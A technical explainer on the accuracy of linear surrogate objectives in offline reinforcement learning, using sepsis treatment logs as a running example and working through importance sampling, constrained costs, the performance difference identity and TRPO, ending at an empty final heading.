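# Accuracy of linearised surrogate objectives in offline policy optimisation

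## Policies, logged data and safety limits

Offline policy optimisation uses a record of past decisions to choose a rule for making new ones, without trying the rule out first. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose effects build up over time. It is difficult because the record holds outcomes only for what people or machines actually did, and a new rule leads to situations that the old rule seldom produced. Many methods therefore optimise a linear surrogate, which approximates the new rule's value by assuming that both rules lead to the same situations. The approximation gets worse as the new rule departs from the old one, which matters most when the new rule must also respect a safety limit.

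### A hospital log as a decision process

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both doses as the illness develops. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses 18,377 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database. Most work on sepsis treatment divides each stay into four-hour steps, so a stay of 80 hours, the longest in the study, contains 20 decisions. For each step, the log records 38 measurements and characteristics of the patient, along with the fluid and vasopressor doses, each as one of five levels. The reward is 100 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies.

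The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. The *state* s is the patient's condition at each step, and the *action* a is the treatment, here one of 5 × 5 = 25 dose combinations. A transition probability P(s′|s, a) gives the chance that the patient's next condition is s′, and a reward r(s, a) scores the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Bedside measurements do not really have this property. Sun and Tang treat the true condition as hidden and train a neural network to compress the patient's history into a summary, which they use as the state.

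A *policy* π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The *behaviour policy*, μ, is the policy that produced the log. Nobody has written down a hospital's μ, because it is the combined habits of many clinicians, so Sun and Tang had to estimate it from what clinicians did for patients in similar states.

The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. Two studies of the same database can be solving quite different problems if they use different discounts. Sun and Tang trained their policies with γ = 0.99, which leaves a reward 20 steps away with 82% of its weight. *Offline Deep Q∗ Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) sets γ = 0.7 to stress the short-term effects of treatment, which leaves the same reward with less than 0.1% of its weight.

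With these pieces in place, the *policy value* is

J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ],

the average discounted total reward if π chose every treatment for every patient. (E_π denotes an average over courses of events under π.) Two related quantities start the clock at a particular state instead of at admission:

V^π(s) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r_t | s_0 = s ]

Q^π(s, a) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r_t | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

The value function V is the expected total from state s onwards under π. The Q-function is the expected total if the first action is a, whatever π would have chosen, and π takes over afterwards. Their difference under the behaviour policy is the *advantage*:

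A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s).

Suppose that in some state clinicians give more fluid half the time and start a vasopressor the other half, and that 90% of patients survive after the first choice and 80% after the second. Ignoring discounting, the Q-values are 90 and 80, V is 85, and the advantages are +5 and −5. In every state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the clinicians choose each treatment. The +5 is the gain from changing treatment once, with the same clinicians back in charge four hours later, whereas a new policy changes treatment at every step.

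The last definition is the *state distribution*,

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

which gives the share of time that patients spend in state s under π, with later visits discounted. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one, provided a finished stay counts as remaining for ever in a final state with no further reward. Policy value then takes a compact form:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ r(s, a) ], with s drawn from d^π and a from π.

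Anyone who proposes a new policy π knows its action probabilities and can estimate rewards from the log where similar cases exist. They don't know d^π, how often patients would reach each state under the new policy, because the log records how often patients reached each state under the clinicians, which is d^μ.

### Offline and online training

In online training, the current policy acts, the algorithm records what happens and updates the policy, and the updated policy collects more data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the offline case, in which the dataset is collected once, training never adds to it, and the policy is deployed only after training ends. Many algorithms reuse data from earlier policies while still gathering new data. These are called "off-policy" but are not offline, because a wrong estimate of an action's value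 still gets tested when a later policy tries that action.

Levine and colleagues consider it unacceptable to use a half-trained policy on hospital patients. Researchers also cannot simply finish the training and then run a trial to see which candidate is best. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) rules out tests on live patients and instead reports proxy measures, including how often the learned policy agrees with the clinician. Agreement is easy to measure but does not show whether patients would do better. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) write that the problem is hard because their sepsis log shows the outcome only at the end of a stay, and only for the treatments that the patient received.

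Levine and colleagues cite an earlier result on imitation that shows how much fresh data can help. Suppose a policy is trained on the correct action for each logged state and errs at a rate ε on states like those in the log. Over H steps, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the policy can also visit states of its own and receive correct answers there, the bound grows as Hε. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, these terms are 4 and 0.2. They differ because one early mistake can carry the policy into unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. This is a worst case, and it assumes the learner is given correct actions, which no hospital log provides.

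### Why a log does not yield the value directly

Averaging the rewards in the log estimates J(μ), the value of what the clinicians did. To estimate J(π) from the same stays, one can reweight them, giving more weight to stays that π would have made likely. This is *importance sampling*. The probability of a whole stay is the probability of its first state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the transition probability after each action. Dividing the probability under π by the probability under μ cancels everything to do with the patient's physiology and leaves

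W = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t),

one importance ratio per step, all multiplied together. Then

J(π) = E_μ[ W × Σ_t γ^t r_t ].

The formula is exact and requires no model of how patients respond. It does require coverage, which means that μ sometimes takes every action that π might take. In principle, a large enough log can therefore determine the value of any policy that meets this condition.

The number of logged trajectories needed for an accurate importance-sampling estimate can grow exponentially with the horizon H. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives a simple example with two actions. The behaviour policy picks each action with equal probability, and the new policy always picks the first. The reward is 1 if the first action is taken H times in a row and 0 otherwise, so the new policy's true value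 is 1. A logged trajectory matches the new policy with probability 2^−H and then has weight 2^H, while all other trajectories have weight 0. With n trajectories, the variance of the estimate is (2^H − 1)/n.

With a log as large as Sun and Tang's (n = 18,377), about 18 trajectories match for 10 decisions, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24, which is poor but usable. For 20 decisions, the chance that a trajectory matches falls to one in 1,048,576. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is exactly 0 about 98% of the time and at least 57 the rest of the time, when the true value is 1.

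The example is a special case, since the new policy never randomises and only a perfect run earns anything. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves a more general version. It assumes that the process under the behaviour policy settles into a stable long-run pattern, that the two policies differ, and that the one-step ratios stay between two positive, finite bounds. Under these assumptions, the variance of full importance sampling is at least exponential in the number of steps for long enough horizons. The weight of a typical trajectory also shrinks towards zero, so the average depends on a few rare trajectories.

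The obvious fixes for the high variance of importance sampling have limits. *Per-decision* importance sampling drops the ratios for actions taken after a reward, since later actions cannot affect it. When the only reward comes at discharge, there are no ratios to drop. Even when there are, dropping them can increase the variance, and Liu and colleagues found a two-step problem in which it rises from 0.12 to 0.24. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which introduces some bias and usually reduces the variance, but Guo and colleagues show that it can still need exponentially many trajectories. A third approach replaces the product of ratios with the ratio of the two policies' state–action distributions. Liu and colleagues show that, under further conditions, the variance then grows no faster than the square of the horizon. However, they assume that this ratio is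 known, and it depends on d^π, the unknown distribution that caused the original problem.

Practitioners track the damage with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted stays that would be about as informative as the reweighted log. Sun and Tang kept 15% of their stays for testing, roughly 2,750. For their main set of policies, trained and tested at the same step length, the effective size was 306 with eight-hour steps, 162 with four-hour steps and 48 with one-hour steps, even after they had capped the weights and blended in some of the clinicians' behaviour to raise it. The decline may not be due only to the horizon, because they also selected policies against a different minimum size for each step length. More worryingly, across their candidate policies, the estimated value was close to the maximum of 100 when the effective size was small and fell as the effective size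 rose. An optimiser that simply picked the highest estimate would therefore favour policies with small effective sizes. One such policy scored 96.9, against 94.1 for the clinicians, with an effective size of about two stays.

### Limits on expected cost

Reward is often not the only concern. A *constrained* Markov decision process, in the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, adds a cost c(s, a) to each step and a limit d on its expected total:

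maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t c_t ].

(The limit d is a single number, unrelated to the state distribution d^π.) There can be several costs, each with its own limit. In the hospital, the cost might be 1 for every four-hour step that a patient spends with dangerously low blood pressure, and the limit might be 2.

The constraint limits an average over stays. If we ignore the discount, a policy under which every patient has low blood pressure for exactly two steps meets the limit. So does a policy under which nine patients in ten never have low blood pressure and the tenth has it for all 20 steps. Excluding the second policy requires a different constraint, such as one on the probability of a very bad stay.

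J_C is a policy value with costs in place of rewards, so the points above about estimating J from a log also apply to it. Achiam and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to enforcing the limit exactly at each update, because checking whether a proposed policy meets the limit requires evaluating a policy that has not yet run. Their algorithm avoids that evaluation by replacing J and J_C with surrogates estimated from the current policy's data. Whichever estimation method is used, an underestimate of J_C, unlike an error in J, can let a policy pass the check when its true expected cost is above d. The amount by which the true expected cost exceeds d is called the *constraint violation*.

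### Measuring how far apart two policies are

Since the variance depends on how much π differs from μ, it helps to have a measure of the difference. The *total variation distance* between two distributions p and q over actions is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|.

It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of actions. The *KL divergence* is

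D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) ln( p(a)/q(a) ),

the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, with actions drawn from p. It is zero only when the distributions coincide, it has no upper limit, and it changes when p and q swap places. *Pinsker's inequality* connects the two measures:

D_TV(p, q) ≤ √( D_KL(p‖q)/2 ).

The coin-tossing behaviour policy has probabilities (0.5, 0.5). If the new policy chooses the first action with probability 0.8, the total variation is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation at 0.310, just above the true 0.3. The table compares this policy with a milder and a more extreme one. Its last column gives the approximate effective size of an 18,377-stay log after 20 such decisions, calculated as the number of stays divided by the average squared weight.

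| New policy π | D_TV | D_KL(π‖μ) | Pinsker ceiling | D_KL(μ‖π) | Effective stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.1003 | 0.020 | about 8,400 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.310 | 0.223 | about 39 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.589 | infinite | fewer than 1 |

Nearly half the log's information remains when the new policy modestly prefers one action, but almost none remains when the preference is strong. The order of the divergence's arguments also matters, as the bottom row shows. The log contains actions that the new policy would never take, so the divergence of μ from π is infinite, although the total variation is only 0.5.

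Pinsker's inequality is useful because, as Achiam and colleagues note, algorithms usually limit the KL divergence, while the error bounds are stated in total variation. Both measures compare action probabilities in one state at a time, so comparing whole policies requires an average over states. Achiam and colleagues average over the states visited by the policy that produced the data. The inequality still holds after this averaging, so the mean total variation is at most the square root of half the mean KL divergence. A log contains the states needed for this average, but not the states that the new policy would visit.

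## The linear surrogate for policy value

The linear surrogate takes an exact formula for the difference between two policies' values and replaces the new policy's unknown state distribution with the behaviour policy's.

### The performance difference identity

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, for any two policies π and μ with the same starting states,

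J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t A^μ(s_t, a_t) ].

The gain from replacing μ with π is the total advantage that π collects along its own trajectories, with each advantage measured against μ. Since d^π counts discounted visits to each state, an equivalent form is

J(π) − J(μ) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A^μ(s, a) ], with s drawn from d^π and a from π.

The proof is short. On average, Q^μ(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the value V^μ of the next state. Therefore

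E_π[ Σ_t γ^t A^μ(s_t, a_t) ]

= E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t + γ V^μ(s_{t+1}) − V^μ(s_t) ) ]

= J(π) − E[ V^μ(s_0) ]

= J(π) − J(μ).

The rewards add up to J(π) because π chose the actions. Each later value V^μ(s_{t+1}) appears twice in the sum, at step t with weight γ^{t+1} and at step t + 1 with weight −γ^{t+1}, so these terms cancel and the only value term left is −V^μ(s_0). Both policies start with the same patients, so V^μ(s_0) averages to J(μ). The argument also works without a discount if the number of steps is fixed, and the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* sets this version as an exercise.

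Suppose π treats each patient for the first t steps and the clinicians take over for the rest of the stay. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected total by γ^t times the average advantage of π's action at that step, in the states that π has produced by then. Moving the handover from admission to discharge replaces μ with π for the whole stay, and summing the changes gives the identity.

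Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that, by the identity, π is at least as good as μ whatever d^π is, provided π's actions have a non-negative average advantage in every state. With exact advantages, choosing the action with the highest advantage in every state therefore cannot do worse than μ. With estimated advantages, Schulman and colleagues expect some states with a negative average to be unavoidable. Whether the gains in other states outweigh these losses then depends on d^π. Whether π meets a cost limit depends on d^π even when the advantages are exact, because it depends on the size of the total as well as its sign.

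### Substituting the logged states

Replacing d^π with d^μ gives the linear surrogate:

L(π) = J(μ) + 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d^μ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A^μ(s, a).

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models, uses the name. Kakade and Langford had already studied the formula's average advantage, which they called the "policy advantage". The surrogate for expected cost, L_C(π), has the same form, with J_C(μ) in place of J(μ) and advantages computed from costs.

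L is linear in the action probabilities π(a|s), up to an additive constant, because everything that multiplies them is fixed by μ. Doubling every change in the action probabilities therefore doubles the predicted gain. The true value J does not generally scale this way, because the chance of reaching a late state depends on products of action probabilities at earlier steps, and J contains these products.

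The surrogate is easy to maximise because it is linear. The action probabilities for each state appear in a single term with a non-negative weight, so an optimiser can treat each state separately. Without a constraint or penalty, it will put all the probability on the action with the largest advantage, however small the margin. The resulting policy is deterministic, except possibly where actions tie, and can be very far from μ.

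The surrogate is reliable close to μ. At π = μ, the advantages average to zero in every state, so L(μ) = J(μ). The gradients of L and J also match at μ. Let g(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) A^μ(s, a) be the average advantage of π's actions in state s. The true gain is a sum of products d^π(s) × g(s), so its derivative is the change in d^π times g, plus d^π times the change in g. The first term is zero at μ because g is zero there, and the second is the derivative of the surrogate. *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization* (2026) gives this proof for problems with a fixed number of steps, assuming that the policy varies smoothly and keeps the same set of possible actions.

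Kakade and Langford state the same fact for mixtures. Suppose the new policy follows π′ with probability α at each step and μ otherwise. The gain is α/(1 − γ) times the policy advantage of π′, plus a remainder of order α². If the policy advantage is positive, a small enough α therefore improves the true value. Finding how small α has to be requires a bound on the remainder, which the matching gradient does not provide.

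### Estimating the surrogate from a log

The log contains states from d^μ but actions from μ, whereas the surrogate needs actions from π. One importance ratio per step corrects for the difference:

L(π) = J(μ) + E_μ[ Σ_t γ^t ρ_t A^μ(s_t, a_t) ], where ρ_t = π(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t).

All the quantities on the right except π's action probabilities concern the behaviour policy. Schulman and colleagues use a simple estimate of Q^μ(s_t, a_t), the discounted total reward that followed the action in the log. They also replace the advantages with Q-values, since this changes the objective only by a constant. In the sepsis log, the outcome of a stay therefore provides an estimate for every dose given during it, because clinicians chose the doses until the end of the stay. In a hospital μ is unknown, so the denominators of the ratios must also be estimated.

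Full importance sampling multiplies the ratios from all the steps, while the surrogate uses them one at a time. When the only reward or cost comes at the end and there is no discount, the surrogate is equivalent to replacing the product W, as the weight on each trajectory's outcome, with

1 + (ρ_0 − 1) + (ρ_1 − 1) + … + (ρ_{H−1} − 1).

*Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (Tang, Valko and Munos, 2020) derives this reading by expanding J in powers of the ratio changes ρ_t − 1. The first-order term equals the surrogate's predicted gain. The second-order term contains products of ratio changes at two different steps, and later terms involve more steps. Where the expansion converges, keeping every term recovers full importance sampling and its high variance.

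The earlier coin-tossing example shows how inaccurate the surrogate can be, despite its lower variance. With 20 decisions, each ratio is 2 for the action that the new policy always picks and 0 for the other. The full weight is therefore either 0 or 1,048,576, while the surrogate's weight always lies between −19 and 21. A perfect run gets a weight of 21 instead of 1,048,576, so the surrogate's value for the new policy is 21/1,048,576, or about 0.00002, when the true value is 1. This still correctly ranks the new policy above the old one, whose value is about 0.000001. But the prediction for the new policy is too small by a factor of about 50,000, and more data would not correct this error.

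*The Cost of Mismatch* (2026) makes a similar point about PPO and GRPO, two algorithms for training language models. It describes their objective as a "frozen-distribution surrogate" and attributes their lower variance to a change in what they optimise. The mismatch between the old policy's data and the new policy's behaviour remains.

Some methods replace the new policy's state distribution with the log's mainly for convenience. *ROAD* (2026), which decides how to mix logged and fresh data when an offline-trained policy continues to learn online, does this to avoid modelling the new policy's distribution. Its other reason is that value estimates are less uncertain in states that the log contains. That is a good argument about *estimation error*, the difference between the surrogate computed from a finite log and from unlimited data, but it has no bearing on whether the new policy will visit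 those states.

### Where the surrogate error comes from

The *surrogate error* is the true value minus the surrogate's value. Subtracting the formula for L from the identity gives

J(π) − L(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s [ d^π(s) − d^μ(s) ] × g(s).

This expression is exact, and the error comes entirely from the change in the state distribution. Each term multiplies the change in how often a state occurs by g(s), the average advantage of π's actions there. If π acts like μ in some state, g(s) is zero and visiting that state more often adds no error. The error can be large when π more often visits states where it also acts differently from μ. Both factors are zero when π equals μ, so for small policy changes the error shrinks roughly with the square of the change.

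The error disappears when there is only one decision. A *contextual bandit* is a problem in which each case calls for one action, which affects that case's reward and nothing else. A hospital that chose a single treatment at admission and recorded survival would be an example, since the choice of treatment does not influence who arrives next. The state distribution d is the same for every policy, so

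J(π) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) r(s, a).

Value is now exactly linear in the policy, and L(π) = J(π) however far π is from μ. Suppose the earlier choice between more fluid and a vasopressor is the only decision in the stay. For a policy that always gives fluid, the surrogate adds fluid's advantage of 5 to the clinicians' value of 85 and correctly predicts 90. A small log could still give poor estimates of the two survival rates, but this would be estimation error.

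The surrogate is also exact in a longer process if the policy changes at only one decision. *Critical-State RL* (2026) applies this to language-model agents that call software tools over several turns. A surrogate for one selected call equals the true expected return of a hybrid policy that follows the updated model at that call and the original model at all others. Error arises because the updated model may also behave differently at the other calls.

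Applying this to each step in turn shows that the gain predicted by the surrogate L is the sum of the gains from using π at one step and μ at all others. This sum leaves out any effect that depends on changing the policy at two or more steps together.

### Two risky steps

A small example shows the omission. At step 1, a risky action leads to state s1 and a safe action ends the process at no cost. In s1, a second risky action costs 1 and a safe action costs nothing. The first risky action might be taking a patient off continuous monitoring and the second giving that patient a large dose, with harm only if both happen. If a policy takes the risky action with probability p1 at step 1 and p2 in s1, its true expected undiscounted cost is J_C = p1 × p2.

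The behaviour policy has p1 = p2 = 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.01. Its cost advantages follow from the definitions:

- In s1, the expected cost is 0.1. The risky action costs 1, so its advantage is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the safe action's advantage is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.
- At step 1, the expected cost is 0.01. The risky action leads to s1, where the behaviour policy's expected cost is 0.1, so its advantage is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. The safe action's advantage is −0.01.

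(A positive advantage is bad here, because it means a higher cost.) Averaging over the new policy's actions gives

step 1: 0.09 p1 − 0.01 (1 − p1) = 0.1 (p1 − 0.1),

state s1: 0.9 p2 − 0.1 (1 − p2) = p2 − 0.1.

Every trajectory goes through step 1, but under the behaviour policy only one in ten reaches s1. The surrogate therefore gives the second average a weight of 0.1:

L_C = 0.01 + 0.1 (p1 − 0.1) + 0.1 (p2 − 0.1).

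Now consider a new policy that takes the risky action half the time at both steps. The surrogate predicts a cost of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, but the true cost is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By the identity, the contribution from step 1 is correct, and the error comes from the weight on the second average. The new policy reaches s1 half the time, so that weight should be 0.5, which gives a contribution of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 instead of 0.04.

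The missing 0.16 is the product of the two changes. Writing each new probability as 0.1 plus a change,

p1 × p2 = 0.01 + 0.1 (p1 − 0.1) + 0.1 (p2 − 0.1) + (p1 − 0.1)(p2 − 0.1).

The first three terms are the surrogate, and the last is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The trajectory weights give the same answer. In a large log, 1% of trajectories contain both risky actions, and each of these actions has an importance ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Full importance sampling gives these trajectories a weight of 5 × 5 = 25 and recovers the true value of 0.25. The surrogate gives them a weight of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, for an estimate of 0.09. The weights differ by 4 × 4 = 16, which is Tang and colleagues' second-order term. There are no higher-order terms because there are only two steps.

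The omission causes little error when the change in policy is small. If both probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.12, the surrogate predicts 0.014 and the true cost is 0.0144. The changes are 20 times smaller than before, and the error is 400 times smaller.

### Three risky steps

Adding a third step makes the underestimate much worse. Suppose harm now requires three risky actions in a row, and a safe action at any point ends the process at zero cost. The behaviour policy, which again takes each risk with probability 0.1, has an expected cost of 0.001. Raising the probability to 0.5 at one step alone increases the expected cost by 0.004, to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The surrogate therefore predicts 0.001 + 3 × 0.004 = 0.013 for the policy that takes each risk half the time. The true expected cost is 0.5³ = 0.125, almost ten times the prediction, compared with less than three times in the two-step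 case.

The table breaks down the two totals by step. "Average advantage" is that of the new policy's actions, measured against the behaviour policy.

| Step | Chance of reaching it, old policy | Chance of reaching it, new policy | Average advantage | Added cost in the surrogate | True added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
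| 3 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Total, with the original 0.001 | | | | 0.013 | 0.125 |

Most of the error comes from the last step, where the new policy's behaviour does the most harm. Only 1% of logged trajectories reach that step, but the new policy would reach it 25 times as often.

### When the surrogate overestimates the cost

The error can also have the opposite sign. In a variant of the two-step example, a single risky action is enough to cause harm. A risky action at step 1 has a cost of 1 and ends the process, while a safe action leads to s1, where a risky action also has a cost of 1. The true expected cost is p1 + (1 − p1) p2, which is 0.19 for the behaviour policy, where both probabilities are 0.1.

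At step 1, the risky action costs 1 and the safe action has an expected later cost of 0.1. The average advantage of the new policy is therefore 0.9 (p1 − 0.1). In s1 it is p2 − 0.1, as before, but the behaviour policy now reaches s1 with probability 0.9. The surrogate is

L_C = 0.19 + 0.9 (p1 − 0.1) + 0.9 (p2 − 0.1).

At (0.5, 0.5) the surrogate predicts 0.91, while the true cost is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The surrogate is too high by 0.16, the same product of changes with the opposite sign. A new policy that takes more risks at step 1 reaches s1 less often, so its risks there add less to the cost than the surrogate predicts.

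The surrogate can also overestimate the cost in the original example, if the new policy takes more risks at one step and fewer at the other. With p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 0.02, the true cost is 0.01, the same as the behaviour policy's, but the surrogate predicts 0.042. It counts the extra trajectories that reach s1 but doesn't apply the new policy's lower risk at s1 to them. An optimiser with a cost limit of 0.02 would therefore reject this policy, even though its true cost is within the limit.

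The sign of the error in each case follows from the error formula. The surrogate underestimates cost when the new policy shifts towards states where its actions are costlier than the behaviour policy's, and overestimates cost when the new policy shifts away from such states. The surrogate can also fall outside the range of possible values. In the original example, it predicts a cost of −0.01 for a policy that takes no risks.

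### Linear in what?

Reinforcement learning uses the word "linear" for two other ideas that are easy to confuse with this one.

*Linear function approximation* represents a value function as a weighted sum of features of the state. For example, V^μ(s) might be a constant plus one coefficient times blood pressure and another times heart rate. The policy is fixed, and the approximation is linear in the coefficients. The approximation fails when the features cannot represent the true values. Kakade and Langford quote a standard result that if the estimated values are off by at most ε in every state, a policy that acts greedily on them can be worse than the original by at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

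The two approximations can fail independently. In the two-step example, a small table holds every value exactly, so there is no function approximation error, but the surrogate is wrong by 0.16. In a one-step problem, the surrogate formula is exact, but a poor linear model of the rewards would give wrong advantages. The two approximations can also be combined to give the policy's true gradient. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) restates an older result, compatible function approximation, which shows that this works if the fitted linear value model's features come from the derivatives of that policy. The result concerns the direction of a small step, so a large step still has surrogate error.

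*State–action frequencies* lead to a different kind of linearity. Define x(s, a) = d^π(s) π(a|s), the discounted share of steps on which the process is in state s and the policy takes action a. Then

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r(s, a),

which is exactly linear in x. One can recover the policy by dividing x(s, a) by the total frequency of state s, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains. The optimiser may not choose any x it likes, since visits to a state have to come from somewhere:

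Σ_a x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) P(s_0 = s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a) x(s, a).

These conditions are also linear, so finding the best policy becomes a linear programme, which can be solved exactly and efficiently. Limits on expected cost can be added as further linear conditions.

In the original two-step example, the expected cost exactly equals the frequency of the risky action in s1. That frequency is p1 × p2, so the product is still there, in the step from policies to frequencies. *Algebraic optimization of sequential decision problems* (2022) describes this step in general as a rational function, a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

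Averaging two policies shows the practical difference. The policy (0.1, 0.1) has a cost of 0.01, and (0.5, 0.5) has a cost of 0.25. Averaging their action probabilities gives (0.3, 0.3), which has a true cost of 0.09 and a surrogate cost of 0.05. Averaging their frequencies is equivalent to choosing one policy by a coin toss at the start and following it throughout, so the cost is the average of the two costs, 0.13. The policy recovered from those frequencies is (0.3, 0.433), because most of the trajectories that reach s1 come from the riskier policy.

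Unlike the surrogate, the linear programme needs the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a). Achiam and colleagues therefore describe linear programming as a solution for constrained problems that are finite and have a known model. When only logged data are available, P must be estimated, and the estimates are least certain for state-action pairs that the behaviour policy rarely produced.

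## Linearising in parameters and in actions

The surrogate is linear in the action probabilities, but algorithms seldom adjust those probabilities directly. Usually a neural network computes them from parameters θ, and the surrogate is a curved function of θ. When the action is a number, such as a dose, an algorithm may instead adjust the action itself, and the Q-function is usually curved in the action. Some methods replace one of these curves with its tangent, the straight line that matches the curve's height and slope at one point. This adds an error separate from the surrogate error, and it can occur even in a one-step problem, where the surrogate is exact.

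### The trust region step

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, maximises L over policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. The current policy plays the part of μ, because it has just collected the data. An exact solution would be expensive, so TRPO first solves a simpler problem. Let Δ be the change in the parameters and g the gradient of L with respect to them, both at the current policy. The predicted gain is then gᵀΔ, the sum of each parameter's change times its slope. The KL divergence is zero at Δ = 0 and never negative, so it has no slope there, and its simplest useful approximation is quadratic:

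maximise gᵀΔ subject to ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average KL divergence. It measures how strongly each combination of parameter changes alters the action probabilities. At the best step the limit is reached exactly and g is proportional to HΔ, so Δ points along H⁻¹g. The limit then fixes the length:

Δ = √( 2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g ) × H⁻¹g.

Even this formula takes a lot of computation for a large network. Schulman and colleagues trained networks with 33,500 parameters to play Atari games, so H would have more than a billion entries. They used the conjugate gradient algorithm, which approximates H⁻¹g from products of H with single vectors, so they never had to build H itself. They found ten iterations to be enough.

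The last stage is a *line search*. TRPO tries the full step, computes the surrogate and the average KL divergence at the new parameters without either Taylor approximation, and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within δ. Schulman and colleagues warn that without this stage the algorithm occasionally takes a step large enough to ruin the policy.

### The error in a one-step problem

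Suppose a policy makes a single decision between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. It chooses the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), a sigmoid function of one parameter, θ. The true value and the surrogate both equal p.

At p = 0.1, the parameter is −2.20 and the slope of p is p(1 − p) = 0.09. Moving the parameter to 0 raises p to 0.5, but the linear approximation gives only 0.1 + 0.09 × 2.20 = 0.30. The quadratic approximation of the KL divergence is also too low, at 0.22 instead of 0.37. An algorithm that used both approximations would underestimate the size of the policy change and the resulting gain.

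Both errors are small for the steps that TRPO takes. Schulman and colleagues set the divergence limit δ to 0.01 in all their robot experiments. In this example H is 0.09, so the step is √(0.02/0.09) = 0.47. The tangent gives p = 0.142, while the actual p is 0.151. The true divergence is 0.0113, slightly over the limit, so the line search rejects the full step. If it then halves the step, p is 0.123 and the divergence is 0.003, which is within the limit.

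### What the line search can detect

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the line-search test, in which the algorithm recomputes the surrogate and the divergence from data it has already collected. It accepts a step only if the surrogate exceeds its old value and the divergence is within the limit, and otherwise keeps the old policy. Because the test does not run the new policy, it can detect errors in the two Taylor approximations but not the surrogate error.

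The earlier example with two risky steps has both kinds of error. Suppose a separate sigmoid parameter controls each probability, and both parameters move to 0, so that both probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.5. There are now three figures for the expected cost:

| Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Tangent in the parameters | 0.05 |
| Surrogate | 0.09 |
| True value | 0.25 |

Recomputing the surrogate replaces 0.05 with 0.09, but the larger gap remains. The same applies when a method linearises a cost limit in the parameters, as Achiam and colleagues do.

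TRPO trains online and collects each batch of data with the updated policy, so a bad step shows up in the next batch. An offline algorithm can run the same line search on its fixed log, but it collects no new data that could reveal a bad step.

Schulman and colleagues' experiments support controlling the step size but do not separate the two errors. They compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, which uses the same direction H⁻¹g but scales it by a fixed multiplier instead of enforcing the KL limit at each update. They tuned this multiplier and ran each algorithm five times per task. TRPO solved all four tasks, while the natural gradient did well on the two easier ones but never learned to hop or walk forwards. A fixed multiplier can produce steps too long for the parameter tangent, the surrogate or both to remain accurate, and the final scores don't distinguish these cases.

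### A tangent to the Q-function

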